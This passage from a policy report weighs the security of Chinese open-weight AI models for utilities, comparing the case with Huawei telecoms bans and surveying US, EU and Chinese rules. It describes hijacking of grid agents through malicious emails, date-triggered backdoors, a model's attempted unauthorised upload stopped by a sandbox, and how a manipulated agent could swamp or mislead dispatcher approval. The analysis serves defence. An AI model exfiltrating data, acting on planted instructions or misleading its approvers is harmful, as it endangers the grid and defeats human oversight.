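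The agent reads fault reports and suppliers' emails, looks up equipment and changes settings. Its outputs now take effect as actions, so a backdoor or a malicious email could make it open breakers, delete backups or send out the network diagrams, which the agencies class among the data most valuable to attackers.

Self-hosting protects the utility least in this job because the agent needs connections that isolation would cut. In Cohere's sandbox, a block on outgoing connections stopped Qwen3.8-Flash-Next's attempted upload to Beijing, and would have stopped it whether the attempt was deliberate or a quirk of training. The utility should likewise let the agent connect only to a short list of approved addresses.

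Next, the operator can limit the agent's permissions. The agent's account could read every breaker's settings but not change them. To open a breaker, the agent would have to file a request for a dispatcher in the control room to approve or reject. CISA and its partners recommend limiting AI's active control of equipment without a human in the loop, and they warn that problems can escalate before operators notice them.

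Approval works only if the dispatcher gets few requests. A dispatcher could properly consider five breaker operations in a shift, but would get more than 400 requests an hour at the typical pace of agents on OpenRouter. The approval screen should show the command itself and a reading from a sensor that the agent can't alter, because a manipulated agent would also supply a plausible reason for its request.

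As a backup to the dispatcher, the utility needs protective equipment that blocks dangerous commands no matter who sends them. The agencies also want a way to fall back on conventional automation or manual control. Manual control is only useful if the staff still know how to run the grid by hand, and they may lose those skills if they leave the work to AI. The logs should record the agent's commands under its own name, so that investigators can tell them from a person's.

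These checks protect one company at a time. If 40 utilities ran the same backdoored weights and the trigger was a date, all 40 agents might start filing false requests on the same morning, perhaps while dispatchers were already coping with a cyberattack. Some dispatchers would make mistakes. This is the best reason not to give such a job to a model from a likely enemy, even if it runs on the utility's own computers. However, a utility that followed the agencies' advice wouldn't let a language model from any country decide whether it was safe to switch on a line.

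### European tests on secure computers

Two EU bodies have begun examining Chinese open-weight models, according to Stanciuc (2026), who cites Politico's reporting in *ENISA and the JRC confirm tests of Chinese open-weight AI models*. The European Commission's Joint Research Centre runs the models on its own secure computers and is also studying the abilities, shortcomings and risks of leading American and European systems. ENISA, the EU's cybersecurity agency, is testing "a couple" of Chinese models.

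The research centre hasn't asked the Chinese developers for special access or licences. That is an advantage of open weights, because a tester who downloads the public file knows that the developer hasn't prepared a cleaner copy for the examination. The Commission evidently thinks isolation makes the models safe enough to study, but it doesn't plan to use them in its daily work. An official told Politico that safety and security were not the main focus of the centre's tests, so a utility may learn little from them about hijacking or backdoors.

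The two bodies are also building a platform, due by the end of 2026, where companies in energy, finance and health can try AI tools on mock networks. The power utility could give its agent a simulated substation there, send the agent hundreds of malicious emails and count how often it tried to open a breaker. This would be a good test for weak defences and permissions, but it would probably miss a backdoor. The European Commission also expects a separate EU capacity for evaluating AI, including its cybersecurity, to be operating in 2027.

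### New versions and new licences

A utility can't use the same downloaded model indefinitely. The agencies note that models may become less accurate as a plant's equipment and processes change, and they advise operators to update and revalidate them regularly. Engineers can check a new version by running it and the old one on the same stored logs and reviewing every summary that differs.

The software that runs the weights needs security updates even when the weights stay the same. On an isolated system, somebody has to bring those updates in on a disk or memory stick, which could also contain malware.

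The developer can also change the licence from one version to the next, or stop publishing weights. Kimi K3's licence has a clause on firms that sell access to the model. It wouldn't necessarily affect a utility that ran the model for itself, but it could affect the maker of the utility's maintenance software, who might then switch to another model without renaming the product. A utility can prepare by storing the licence with the weights and requiring its suppliers to give notice before they change models.

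### Chinese limits on exporting models

Running the model on its own systems is the safest arrangement for an operator, but China may make it the hardest to get. On 16 October 2026, two Chinese ministries proposed adding 40 technologies to the country's export-control list, according to Yicai Global's *China Proposes Export Controls on 40 AI, Biomedicine, and Solar Techs* (2026). The proposal would ban exports of 14 and restrict exports of the other 26. Twenty-three of the 40 concern AI, including large language models and agents. Yicai Global describes the revision as routine and not directed at any particular country.

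Beijing wants closer oversight of companies that transfer a model or deploy it on servers abroad. ChinaTechNews' *China won't stop its AI from going global* (2026) reports that foreigners who use a Chinese model through an API, website or app would not be affected, citing a social media account affiliated with China's state broadcaster. An American utility might therefore find it easier to send its maintenance logs to Hangzhou through an API than to download a new model and keep the logs on its own systems.

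The new rules have not stopped open releases so far. EconoTimes' *China Drafts Controls on 23 AI Technologies, Separates Service Access* (2026) reports that developers have had to register some transfers in advance since 16 October, and that DeepSeek and MiniMax had done so by 22 October. The weights of GLM-5.3 became public as the ministries issued their draft controls. But the draft would ban exports of technology that generates malicious code and restrict technology that finds software flaws, according to EconoTimes' *China Proposes AI Cyber Export Controls as GLM-5.3 Weights Go Public* (2026). Any strong coding model can do both to some degree, so the effect on open releases depends heavily on how officials interpret those entries.

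Beijing could impose broader limits. Commerce ministry officials met Alibaba, ByteDance and Z.ai in the summer to discuss restricting overseas access to the most advanced models, both closed and open. The Straits Times' *Beijing is looking at curbing overseas access to China’s top AI models* (2026) quotes sources who said the limits might cover only future models. In *China weighs open-weight AI’s security risks against national tech innovation strategy* (Shen, 2026), Mark Witzke, a researcher on US-China technology policy, said Beijing might come to find its leading models too dangerous to release. Webster thinks officials could well tighten control if the models became a cyber threat to China itself, but he doubts that fear of dissidents would make them do it.

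None of this would affect the file already on the utility's machine, only the supply of newer ones.

### What an AI bill of materials would record

All these precautions assume that the utility knows which model it has, but it often may not. Anysphere sold Composer 2 under its own brand before an outsider traced it to Kimi. Some control equipment now comes with built-in AI that may need an internet connection to work. Thousands of open-weight models with their safeguards removed are in circulation, according to CFG's *Response to the European Open Digital Ecosystem Strategy*, and a supplier could unknowingly build on one.

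A software bill of materials is a list of the components in a program, much like the ingredients on a food packet. CISA and its partners advise operators to demand one from OT suppliers, and to ask where the AI models in a product run. They treat the minimum contents as the same for AI as for other software, and refer to a G7 paper for possible additions. For the utility's maintenance software, a useful list would include:

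- the name, version and developer of the original model
- the fingerprint of the original weights and of the supplier's altered version
- every company that trained the model further, and on what data
- the software that runs the weights
- the licence, and where the model runs

Such a list is most useful after somebody finds a fault. When Cohere published its warning about Qwen3.8-Flash-Next in October, a utility with complete lists could have searched them in minutes for products containing the model, instead of having to call every supplier.

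The list is much weaker as proof that a product has no Chinese model in it. The supplier writes the list and can omit a model's origin if it wants to hide it. The fingerprints don't help the utility catch this, because any further training changes the file and gives it a completely different fingerprint. The training data entry will often be blank too.

Even an honest list can leave out where a model's flaws came from. A list that gave only the original model would make DeepSeek's version of Llama look American, although CrowdStrike found R1's pattern of insecure code in it. Mendès France found a similar problem in Mistral Medium, which Mistral developed itself. When he asked in Chinese about the camps in Xinjiang, the model denied that they existed, or simply answered no, 69 times out of 70, but it never did so in French or English. A list that named Mistral as the developer would not reveal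 this slant, which might come from Chinese web pages in the training data or from another model's answers.

The usual bill of materials also lists what is inside a program but not the tools used to write it. If a contractor used a Chinese model to write the breaker software, the list would include the program's code libraries but not the model. The utility would have to require the contractor to disclose its coding tools separately, and it would need to review the code whatever the contractor disclosed.

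## How far the Huawei comparison holds

Huawei, a private company based in Shenzhen, became the world's largest maker of telecoms equipment partly by charging less than its Western rivals. ZTE is a smaller Chinese competitor with state shareholders. Supporters of excluding Chinese AI models from critical infrastructure often cite the American experience with both companies as a warning. The strength of this warning depends on what investigators found in the equipment and how closely a downloaded model resembles that equipment.

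### The American bans

*Investigative Report on the U.S. National Security Issues* (Rogers and Ruppersberger, 2012), by the leaders of the House intelligence committee, argued that China had the means, opportunity and motive to use telecoms companies for malicious purposes. It advised keeping Huawei and ZTE out of government systems and urged private companies to look for other suppliers. The report relied on classified material and on the two companies' evasive answers and ties to the Chinese state. The committee did not search the equipment for flaws, which it considered beyond its expertise.

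ZTE replied that the committee had focused too narrowly on where suppliers were based, rather than on whether their equipment was secure. In its statement, which Converge Digest reproduces, ZTE complained that the committee had ignored Western suppliers and their Chinese manufacturing partners, which provided most of the equipment in American networks. It wanted the same checks for every supplier. Opponents of an origin rule now make a similar argument about AI models.

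Congress enacted part of the committee's advice in August 2018. Section 889 of that year's defence act forbids federal agencies to buy Huawei or ZTE equipment for any important part of a system. Since August 2020 it has also forbidden them to contract with companies that use such equipment, even in work unrelated to the contract.

In November 2019 the Federal Communications Commission (FCC), which regulates American phone networks, barred carriers from spending the rural service subsidies it controls on equipment from companies it considered a security threat. It formally designated Huawei and ZTE as such threats on 30 June 2020. Congress also set up a fund to pay for removing the equipment. Only carriers with ten million customers or fewer can claim from it, according to PolicyRisk's *Secure and Trusted Communications Networks Reimbursement Program*.

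Congress and the FCC did all this without publicly showing that Huawei had spied on or sabotaged an American network.

### What British inspectors found in Huawei's code

Britain let its carriers use Huawei equipment but inspected it. Huawei opened the Huawei Cyber Security Evaluation Centre (HCSEC) in Oxfordshire in 2010 under an agreement with the government. Huawei owned the centre, but the staff of about 40 needed the same security clearance as British intelligence officers, and outside auditors checked every year that Huawei's headquarters was not interfering. The head of Britain's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) chaired the oversight board. The inspectors could read Huawei's source code. No foreign government is known to have that level of access to the training of a Chinese AI model.

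Britain's centre for evaluating Huawei equipment completed 39 product evaluations in 2018 and told carriers about several hundred vulnerabilities and other issues, according to the *Huawei Cyber Security Evaluation Centre (HCSEC) Oversight Board Annual Report 2019* (2019). Many of the flaws were serious and elementary, such as default passwords, weak cryptography and memory errors that an outsider could exploit over a public connection. An attacker with the right access might have read customers' traffic or stopped part of a network. The centre's oversight board could give "only limited assurance" that Britain could manage the risk in the long term.

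The inspectors also couldn't be sure that the source code they read matched the software running on Huawei's equipment. A build process turns source code into the file that the equipment runs, and Huawei's was so disorderly that the centre could not rebuild those files and show that they matched. The running software could therefore have contained a backdoor that did not appear in the code the inspectors read. The *Huawei Cyber Security Evaluation Centre (HCSEC) Oversight Board Annual Report 2020* (2020) explains that they had matched eight builds by the end of 2019, but only through a special project.

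That year the centre also found flaws in Huawei's fixed-line products that were bad enough for carriers to take what the board called "extraordinary action". Huawei fixed the flaws but introduced another major fault in doing so. As far as the NCSC knew, nobody had exploited the vulnerabilities in Britain.

In both years the NCSC wrote that it did not believe the defects were a result of Chinese state interference. Huawei's *Media Statement Regarding the 2019 HCSEC Oversight Board Report* (2019) quotes that sentence. The sentence covers only the defects the inspectors found, so it doesn't rule out a backdoor they missed. But they had looked harder than any other outsiders are known to have done, and they found bad engineering.

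The inspectors would have needed stronger evidence to prove a deliberate backdoor, such as hidden code with no other plausible purpose. A default password might be a deliberate backdoor or a shortcut that a programmer forgot to remove, and an intelligence service could use it either way. The British findings, like the hijacking tests of DeepSeek's agents, therefore prove that there were security weaknesses but not that they were deliberate.

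### The claims of secret access

In February 2020 American officials made a more serious accusation in the Wall Street Journal. They said that for more than a decade Huawei had secretly kept access to the tools that let police tap calls. Governments around the world require telecoms equipment to include these tools, but the manufacturer is not supposed to be able to use them without the carrier's permission, as Meyer (2020) explains in Fortune. Robert O'Brien, the national security adviser, said there was evidence that Huawei had "the capability secretly to access sensitive and personal information", according to Axios' *Huawei equipment has secret "back doors," U.S. officials claim* (2020).

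If this is true, Huawei deliberately built a backdoor, because it would have had to preserve the access and hide it from its customers. But The Register (2020) reports that the officials described what Huawei could do and declined to say whether they had seen it break into a network this way. They said other manufacturers lacked the same ability, but gave no details of where Huawei could get in, according to Techdirt's *US Takes Baby Steps Toward Providing Actual Public Evidence Of Huawei Spying* (2020).

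Allied governments apparently saw more. The United States kept the intelligence highly classified until late 2019, then gave details to Britain, Germany and others, according to the Benton Institute's *US Officials Say Huawei Can Covertly Access Telecom Networks*. Britain still decided in January 2020 to allow Huawei a limited role in its 5G networks. Either the intelligence did not convince the British, or they thought they could contain the risk.

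Huawei wrote in its *Media Statement Regarding WSJ "Backdoor" Story* that it had never covertly accessed a telecoms network and did not "have the capability to do so". However, an unnamed senior Huawei official had told the Wall Street Journal that access without the carrier's permission was "extremely implausible and would be discovered immediately". Lin (2020), in *Senior Huawei Official Acknowledges Ability to Clandestinely Access Mobile Networks*, points out that the official did not call it impossible. A carrier would catch such an intrusion only by watching constantly, and he thinks that any defence relying on constant vigilance will eventually fail.

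Lin is right about the wording, but he relies heavily on one remark. Any company that writes the software for a phone network could probably build in secret access, and Ericsson could hardly deny it. His point about vigilance is stronger, and it applies equally when a dispatcher is supposed to check every command from an AI agent. Lin also notes that American officials had published none of the evidence they said they had.

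### Why Britain changed its mind

In July 2020 the British government told carriers to stop buying Huawei 5G equipment by the end of the year and to remove what they had from their 5G networks by the end of 2027. The main reason was a new American export rule that could cut Huawei off from the chips and design tools it relied on. The National Cyber Security Centre expected Huawei to substitute other parts, which would make the equipment harder to vet. The government had not announced finding a backdoor.

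Earlier American sanctions had already begun to have this effect. The HCSEC Oversight Board reports that the United States put Huawei on its Entity List in 2019, which delayed some of the inspectors' tools. Huawei also started replacing American components. The centre warned that it would need to put more effort into hardware and might have to examine fewer products.

Britain's decision therefore suggests that a carrier can suffer when its supplier gets caught in a dispute between governments, but it is poor evidence that Huawei's equipment contained a backdoor. An operator with a downloaded Chinese model is less exposed to such disputes, because sanctions on the developer would not change the file it already has.

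### Removing the equipment

Congress provided $1.9 billion in December 2020 for the American removal programme, known as "rip and replace", but the FCC later approved cost estimates of $4.98 billion, so the fund covered only about 38% of the work. In December 2024, Congress allowed the FCC to borrow the missing $3.08 billion, and the FCC did so the following March.

The FCC has since repaid the loan with proceeds from a radio frequency auction, according to Broadband Breakfast's *FCC Returns $3.08 Billion to Treasury* (2026). The widely quoted $5 billion is the programme's approved budget, but by 29 May 2026 the FCC had approved only about $1.49 billion in claims.

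The FCC's *Secure and Trusted Communications Networks Reimbursement Program Eighth Report* (2026) records that carriers had finished 53 of 126 replacement projects by June 2026. Six months earlier they had finished 13, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Nearly Half of Rip and Replace Projects Done, FCC Tells Congress* (2026). Congress was responsible for much of the delay before that, because carriers did not have full funding until spring 2025.

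Other problems remained after the money arrived. About 35% of the carriers that sent the FCC their latest updates had trouble getting replacement equipment, 15% lacked workers, 15% had lost time to bad weather and 11% were waiting for permits or access to sites. The FCC extended the original deadline of 8 May 2026 for most of the carriers that had not finished, and by September most of them had until 8 November.

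The FCC's *Streamlined Resolution of Requests* (2026) describes four carriers that needed more time than their deadlines allowed. In northern Wisconsin, Country Wireless had five masts left to do, but their owner allowed only certified crews to work on them, and the crew Country Wireless had booked withdrew. NfinityLink received power equipment that didn't work and suffered a ransomware attack. It then faced a wait of up to a year for core network equipment because data-centre builders were buying up the supply. Its deadline is now March 2027.

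### A base station and a model compared

The table compares a Huawei base station with a Chinese model that an operator has downloaded and runs on its own computers. A base station is the radio equipment at a mast that connects phones to the network.

| | Huawei base station | Downloaded Chinese model | Which is safer? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Remote maintenance | The maker supplies patches and may service the equipment remotely | The developer has no connection to the file | Model |
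| Inspection | Experts can read the source code if the maker provides it | Anyone can test the exact file, but nobody can read it | Model for ordinary flaws, base station for backdoors |
| Position in the network | Carries customers' calls and data | Reaches only what the operator connects to it | Model, unless it is an agent with broad permissions |
| Ease of replacement | Needs new hardware, crews and permits | Needs a new file and retesting | Model |
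| Traceability | A physical object at a known site | Easy to copy, alter and rename | Base station |
| Dependence on the supplier | Needs patches and spare parts | Keeps working, but ages | Model |
| Alternative suppliers | A few large companies | Many closed models, fewer strong open-weight ones | Model, by a small margin |

A service hosted in China would compare much worse, because its developer would have a permanent connection to the customer.

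**Inspection.** The British inspectors could read Huawei's source code but could not be sure that the equipment in use was running that code. A utility that downloads a model's weights knows exactly which file it is running, but it can't read the weights as inspectors read source code. It also can't rebuild the file from source, as the British tried to do with Huawei's software, because developers usually keep the training data and code private.

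A published model has one clear advantage over Huawei's equipment in that it is the same file everywhere, so a weakness that a laboratory in Cambridge finds will also be in a utility's copy in Ohio. In 2019, Huawei supplied five versions of its 5G base station to four British carriers, and the inspectors could not rely on foreign tests because they had no evidence that carriers abroad used the same software. Having identical copies helps with flaws that testers can trigger, but a backdoor is harder to find in a model than in a base station, where it has to exist as instructions that a skilled analyst can follow.

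The British inspectors normally told the NCSC, the affected carriers and Huawei about a flaw at the same time, but they could delay giving Huawei the details if the flaw was of national significance, and did so in 2019. A utility that discovers how to hijack a Chinese model might want to be similarly careful about telling the developer, since China's vulnerability rules might require it to pass the report to a ministry.

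A carrier can't keep a base station away from its customers' traffic, because the equipment has to carry it, but a utility can let a model read only old maintenance logs.

Replacing a model also avoids most of the delays in the removal programme, because it doesn't require tower crews or travel to remote sites. Broadband Breakfast's *FCC Grants 26 Rip and Replace Extensions* reports that one carrier needed a helicopter to reach sites without roads. DoorDash expected to replace most of its Chinese models almost immediately.

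But one part of the telecoms work has an equivalent in AI. By July 2026, Copper Valley Wireless, in Alaska, had removed all its Chinese equipment but still had to get two new gateways working with other companies' systems. A utility that replaced the model in an agent would likewise have to retest the agent's connection to every system it uses. For a control system, this could take much longer than downloading the model.

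**Traceability.** The House chairmen are right that a renamed derivative of a Chinese model is harder to find than a radio on a mast. American carriers knew enough about their equipment to submit more than 57,000 claims for removing it.

Hardware can go missing too. A Utah internet provider paid $11,000 to settle an FCC case after admitting it could not confirm that it had properly destroyed its Huawei equipment, according to Law360's *Utah Broadband Settles FCC Probe Over Lost Huawei Gear*. Foreign parts can also end up inside other companies' products, much as Kimi ended up inside Composer 2. Law360's *FCC Wants To Extend Covered List's Reach To Components* reports that the FCC announced plans in July 2026 to extend its list of banned equipment to components.

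**Suppliers.** British carriers relied on Huawei to fix an ageing operating system that another company had written. By December 2019, Huawei and the carriers had updated or replaced only 17% of the affected circuit boards, and American sanctions had probably made support harder to get. A downloaded model doesn't need this kind of support from its developer.

A Western carrier that gave up Huawei could choose mainly among Ericsson, Nokia and Samsung. A company giving up a Chinese model has more choice overall, but much less if it wants a powerful model it can run itself. Some companies would probably move to an American hosted service. They would get a supplier from a friendlier country but lose the control that comes with having their own copy.

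### Act early or wait for proof?

The House chairmen conclude from the Huawei case that Washington should act before American companies come to depend on Chinese models. In the foreword to their November report, published by the House Homeland Security Committee, they write that Huawei's customers, mostly small rural carriers, kept buying after the 2012 warning because the equipment was affordable and worked. A ban on new purchases did not remove the equipment that carriers had already installed.

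The chairmen use DJI, the Chinese drone maker, as a second example. Police forces, farmers and surveyors bought its cheap drones, as did companies that inspect power grids, water systems and pipelines. DJI drones were already widely used in many American industries when the federal government restricted new foreign-made models in December 2025. This shows how quickly a cheap product can spread, but the chairmen cite no case of sabotage by a DJI drone. The restriction also applies to foreign drones generally, so an American buyer can't avoid it by switching to a new model from an ally.

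Critics draw the opposite lesson, that governments should not impose large costs over unproven suspicions. In Techdirt's *Surprise* (2022), Karl Bode objected that the estimated cost of removal had jumped from $1.8 billion to $5.6 billion although nobody had proven the accusations. He repeated the objection in Techdirt's *Congress Still Trying To Fund Plan To Rip Huawei Gear Out* (2024).

The two lessons conflict less than they seem to. Suppose removing a supplier costs *C*, a successful act of sabotage would do harm *H*, and removal lowers the chance of sabotage by *p*. Removal is worth the money if *p* × *H* is greater than *C*. If sabotage would do $500 billion of harm (an invented figure), spending $5 billion on removal is worthwhile only if it lowers the chance by more than one percentage point. If the government could have kept the equipment out from the start for $1 billion, any reduction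 above 0.2 points would have been enough. So a government that acts early needs less evidence. But *p* includes only the risk that removal eliminates, and removing one supplier does not stop Chinese hackers from getting in through other suppliers' equipment, as they have done in American networks.

Acting early is the right lesson only if removal becomes much more expensive with time and an acceptable alternative exists in the meantime. Huawei equipment met the first condition, although the funding gap made removal look slower than it had to be. It met the second less well, because rural carriers bought Huawei for its price and might have needed subsidies to buy anything else. The first condition fails for most of the AI models DoorDash runs, but it could easily hold for a model that a vendor has built into control equipment, or for derivatives that have spread through products whose buyers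 don't know about them.

Waiting for proof makes sense only if it is likely to arrive before the damage, or if cheaper precautions can limit the damage until then. A well-hidden backdoor might not be discovered until somebody uses it, so much depends on the precautions. Britain's precautions against Huawei had mixed results. Inspections found a great many flaws, and in both reports the NCSC still considered them, together with the rest of its strategy, the best way to manage the risk. But Huawei was slow to improve, and after nearly a decade of inspections the oversight board could still offer only limited assurance.

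Bode's objection also concerns only the accusation of spying. By 2019 the British board had ample proof of bad engineering, and it warned that new Huawei products would be hard to manage safely until the company fixed the causes. That warning did not depend on whether Beijing had ever asked Huawei to spy. A utility can likewise reject a model solely because tests show that it follows instructions hidden in a stranger's email.

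## Restrictions in force and proposed, and what they cost

In early December 2026, no federal rule barred privately owned American utilities from using Chinese models, unless they were working for the Defense Department or an intelligence agency. Zhou (2026), in *Washington Is Not Banning Chinese Open-Weight Models*, describes an approach that combines procurement bans with technical defences against distillation and support for American competitors. A CNBC report from the summer, reposted on Slashdot, noted that the law did not stop companies from using Chinese models. The security standards for the high-voltage grid do require utilities to plan for risks from their vendors, but they let each utility decide whether to reject a model under its plan.

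### Section 1532 and defence contractors

The main rule in force is Section 1532 of the defence act for fiscal year 2026, which became law in December 2025. It gave the secretary of defence 30 days to have "covered artificial intelligence" removed from the department's systems and devices. The term covers AI developed by DeepSeek or its parent company, High Flyer, including any "successor" AI, and AI from any entity that High Flyer owns, funds or supports, or in which it holds at least 20%. The text appears in AGORA's database of AI laws as *National Defense Authorization Act for Fiscal Year 2026, Section 1532*.

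That definition does not name Alibaba, Moonshot, Zhipu or MiniMax. They belong to a wider category of companies that are based in China, Russia, Iran or North Korea, are under those countries' influence, or appear on certain US government lists. For this category, the secretary only had to "consider" issuing guidance against models that he judged a risk to national security. The act itself therefore required the Pentagon to remove DeepSeek's R1 but not Alibaba's Qwen.

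Several summaries make the section sound broader than it is. The Congressional Research Service's *Cyber and Artificial Intelligence Provisions in the FY2026 National Defense Authorization Act* (2026) describes it as prohibiting systems from China and three other countries. Two law firms' notes to clients, WilmerHale's *What the NDAA Means for AI and Cybersecurity* and Freshfields' *AI Supply Chain and Security* (2026), describe it similarly. A contractor that relied on these summaries might pay to remove a Kimi model that it could lawfully keep if the secretary had issued no guidance on Moonshot.

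Contractors may not use covered AI when performing a contract with the department. For example, a power company with a contract to run the electricity network on an army base could not use DeepSeek to plan repairs there, but it could use it to plan repairs for its civilian customers. The Huawei rule in Section 889 is much stricter because it also covers equipment that a contractor uses in unrelated work.

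Freshfields expects that contractors and even their subcontractors will have to certify that they comply. A false certification could lead to a lawsuit under the False Claims Act, which lets the government recover up to three times its losses from a company that knowingly makes a false claim for payment.

The secretary can waive the ban case by case on four grounds: scientific research; testing and analysis for national security; counterterrorism, counterintelligence and other military operations; and "mission critical functions". The last ground is surprisingly wide, given that a bad model would do the most harm there. The secretary must take whatever steps he considers necessary to reduce the risk, but the act doesn't specify any.

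According to the Congressional Research Service, Section 6604 instructs the director of national intelligence to write guidelines that require the removal of DeepSeek and its successors from intelligence agencies' systems and related ones. A private utility would presumably have to comply only if it ran such a system for an agency.

In the same act, Congress adopted something close to the common standard that opponents of an origin rule want, but only for the military. Section 1512 requires a security policy for all AI that the Defense Department uses, covering risks such as data poisoning and jailbreaking. According to WilmerHale, Section 1533 gives a new team until June 2027 to complete a framework for assessing models' performance and security. These requirements will also apply to American models, so they may eventually affect more contractors than the ban on DeepSeek does.

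### Evaluations and device bans

The White House's AI Action Plan of July 2025 told CAISI to study Chinese frontier models and, "as appropriate", publish evaluations of their censorship and their agreement with Communist Party talking points (AGORA, *2025 AI Action Plan*, 2025). The instruction doesn't mention hijacking or backdoors, which may help explain why CAISI tested Kimi K2 Thinking for political slant but published nothing on how easily an outsider could hijack it.

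The plan contains no instruction to stop using Chinese models. It even calls for a Commerce Department agency to help "drive adoption" of open-weight models by small and medium-sized businesses, without limiting this to American models. A small electricity company that adopted an open-weight model as a result might well have chosen Qwen.

Texas, New York and Virginia banned DeepSeek from state government devices in early 2025, and other states followed. These orders apply to public employees, so a private water utility does not have to obey them. A publicly owned one may have to, depending on the wording of its state's order.

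Other governments acted at about the same time, mostly because of data collection. Italy's data protection authority blocked DeepSeek's app over its handling of personal data. South Korea suspended new downloads in February 2025 and allowed them again in April, after DeepSeek revised its privacy policy. Australia banned DeepSeek's products from federal government devices. Taiwan told critical infrastructure operators, as well as government agencies, not to use DeepSeek.

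A developer can satisfy a privacy regulator by changing how it handles data, as DeepSeek did in South Korea, but such changes won't satisfy a rule based on the developer's country of origin.

### Proposals in Congress

Representatives John Moolenaar, a Republican, and Raja Krishnamoorthi, a Democrat, introduced the No Adversarial AI Act in June 2025. MeriTalk reports that the bill would stop federal agencies from buying or using AI from companies tied to China and other adversaries unless they got approval from Congress and the White House budget office. It would allow limited exceptions for research and counterterrorism, according to MarketBeat's *Bipartisan bill aims to block Chinese AI from federal agencies*. Moolenaar was still asking for a ban on Chinese models in federal systems in November 2026, so the bill had evidently not become law by then.

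He made that request in the joint House report, which contains 12 recommendations. The House Homeland Security Committee (2026) groups them under five aims: building an American alternative, knowing which models are running, sharing threat information, punishing illicit distillation, and setting durable rules with allies. Bot Mutiny describes a proposal to keep Chinese models out of high-risk functions in critical infrastructure. The proposal would also ban them from federal agencies' systems and from work on federal contracts, with waivers only in limited cases. The chairmen also want an AI bill of materials, systematic evaluations of Chinese models, and a standard for recording where models come from. None of these recommendations would bind a utility unless Congress or an agency acted on it.

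The defence act for fiscal year 2027 was further along. By mid-October the House had passed one version and the Senate Armed Services Committee had produced another. *Important Asia Provisions in the House and Senate* (Cooper and Burke, 2026) compares the two. A new text, the *Michael D. Rogers National Defense Authorization Act for Fiscal Year 2027* (U.S. House of Representatives, 2026), is dated 8 December. It includes three measures to limit exports of chips and chipmaking machines, and Congress was on track to pass them within days, according to *House defense bill adds AI Overwatch, Chip Security and Match Acts* (AIAIAI.FYI, 2026), which cites Bloomberg. Congress had left a chip measure out of the previous year's act after reported opposition in the White House.

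None of the three export measures would stop a utility from running Qwen. A defence contractor would still have to check the final act for changes to Section 1532.

| Measure | Status in early December 2026 | Whom it binds | Would it bind a private utility? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Section 1532 | In force | The Defense Department and its contractors | Only in work on a Defense Department contract |
| Section 6604 | In force | Intelligence agencies | Presumably only if it runs a system for one |
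| AI Action Plan | Government policy | Federal agencies | No |
| State device bans | Issued from early 2025 | State employees | No |
| No Adversarial AI Act | Not enacted | Federal agencies | No |
| House report's bar on high-risk functions | Recommendation | Critical infrastructure operators | Yes |
| Chip measures in the 2027 defence act | Before Congress | Exporters of chips and chipmaking machines | No |

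### Rules that name a company

Section 1532 identifies a model by its developer, which is difficult once another company has altered it. Suppose an American start-up fine-tunes DeepSeek's weights on utility manuals and sells the result as GridHelper. The start-up could argue that it developed GridHelper itself. The government could reply that most of the model's abilities came from DeepSeek, or that GridHelper is "successor" AI. The section doesn't define "successor", and Freshfields expects the word to raise complex questions.

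A ban that names the developer can also cover one model and miss another with the same faults. It covers DeepSeek's version of Llama because DeepSeek made it, although the original weights are American. It would probably not cover a model that an American company trained on R1's answers, even if that model had inherited R1's tendency to write insecure code on sensitive subjects.

Cursor could soon provide a real example. According to the CNBC report on Slashdot, SpaceX, a major defence contractor, is buying the company for $60 billion. Cursor's Composer 2 is derived from Moonshot's Kimi. The mandatory part of Section 1532 doesn't mention Moonshot, so SpaceX's engineers could use Composer 2 on a Pentagon contract without breaking that part of the law. If the secretary issued guidance against Moonshot's models, SpaceX could still argue that Cursor's engineers had developed Composer 2.

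Congress could close this gap by covering any model that contains weights a Chinese company trained. The rule would apply to GridHelper and Composer 2, but also to more than 100,000 derivatives of Qwen, many from hobbyists and small firms with no connection to China. Enforcing it would require finding these models, but a download leaves no customs record and often no invoice. Airbnb and DoorDash, for example, had paid no Chinese developer.

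Certificates help only partly, because they rely on suppliers being honest. The False Claims Act also covers deliberate ignorance, so a contractor has a good reason to ask its suppliers which models they use. But if a supplier lied, the contractor might sign a false certificate in good faith while the banned model stayed in its systems. A bill of materials also relies on the supplier's honesty. Outsiders can sometimes trace a model without the supplier's help, as happened with Composer 2, but this takes luck and skill.

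### Export controls and published weights

Khawam (2026) argues in *How Export Controls Can—and Cannot—Reduce the Risks of Open-Weight Models* that developers lose control of a model once they publish its weights, and that export controls can still work, but only at the right chokepoints. The June order against Anthropic, a licence requirement, is an example of a chokepoint. Anthropic ran the models on computers it controlled, so it could comply by switching them off. If it had published the weights, people around the world would have had their own copies, which neither Anthropic nor the government could have switched off.

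American export controls are also limited when the model is Chinese, because they govern what leaves the United States, and a utility that downloads Zhipu's GLM is importing it. Zhipu's place on the Entity List restricts what Americans may send to the company, but American companies have continued to use its models. Zhou reports that by mid-October 2026 the government had not added any Chinese open-weight developer to the list over distillation. Adding one would not have removed copies of its models from American servers.

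Chip controls are more promising because training a new model takes many chips. They could make future Chinese models weaker or delay their release, which would gradually make American models more attractive. But they would do nothing about a backdoor in a model that a utility already has, and they might leave the utility with an ageing model for longer if its supplier took more time to release a replacement.

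Anthropic has also made distillation harder. According to Zhou, in October it stopped letting users edit a conversation's history, which limits one way of extracting Claude's reasoning. This too affects the quality of later Chinese models but not of those already published.

### Banning a product or a function

Section 1532 is a product ban, meaning that it forbids a named model or supplier in every job. On an army base, it applies equally to a DeepSeek model that summarises cafeteria feedback and one that operates the circuit breakers. The House chairmen's proposal for infrastructure is a function ban, which would keep Chinese models out of high-risk functions and leave other uses alone.

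A function ban fits the evidence better, because the harm a model could do depends heavily on what it can reach, and a saboteur could do little through a model used for customer service. It should also be cheaper to enforce, because an inspector could visit a power company's control room and ask about the few models connected to equipment, instead of searching every program in the company.

But Congress would have to define "high-risk function" carefully. If the term covered only sending commands to equipment, a Chinese model could still write the controller's code or prepare the maintenance summaries that engineers rely on. A definition that included anything that could influence equipment might cover almost every office computer at a utility. An agent's role can also change after an inspection. For example, a company might start with an agent that only reads breaker settings, then let it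 change them to save a dispatcher's time.

In its advice on operational technology, CISA recommends against using any language model for safety decisions, which suggests a rule based on what a model is used for, regardless of where it comes from. If Congress made that advice binding, a separate bar on Chinese models would add nothing for safety decisions. The bar would still matter for less direct uses, such as an agent that drafts switching requests for a dispatcher to approve, where a backdoor in a model shared by 40 utilities might cause trouble at all of them on the same day.

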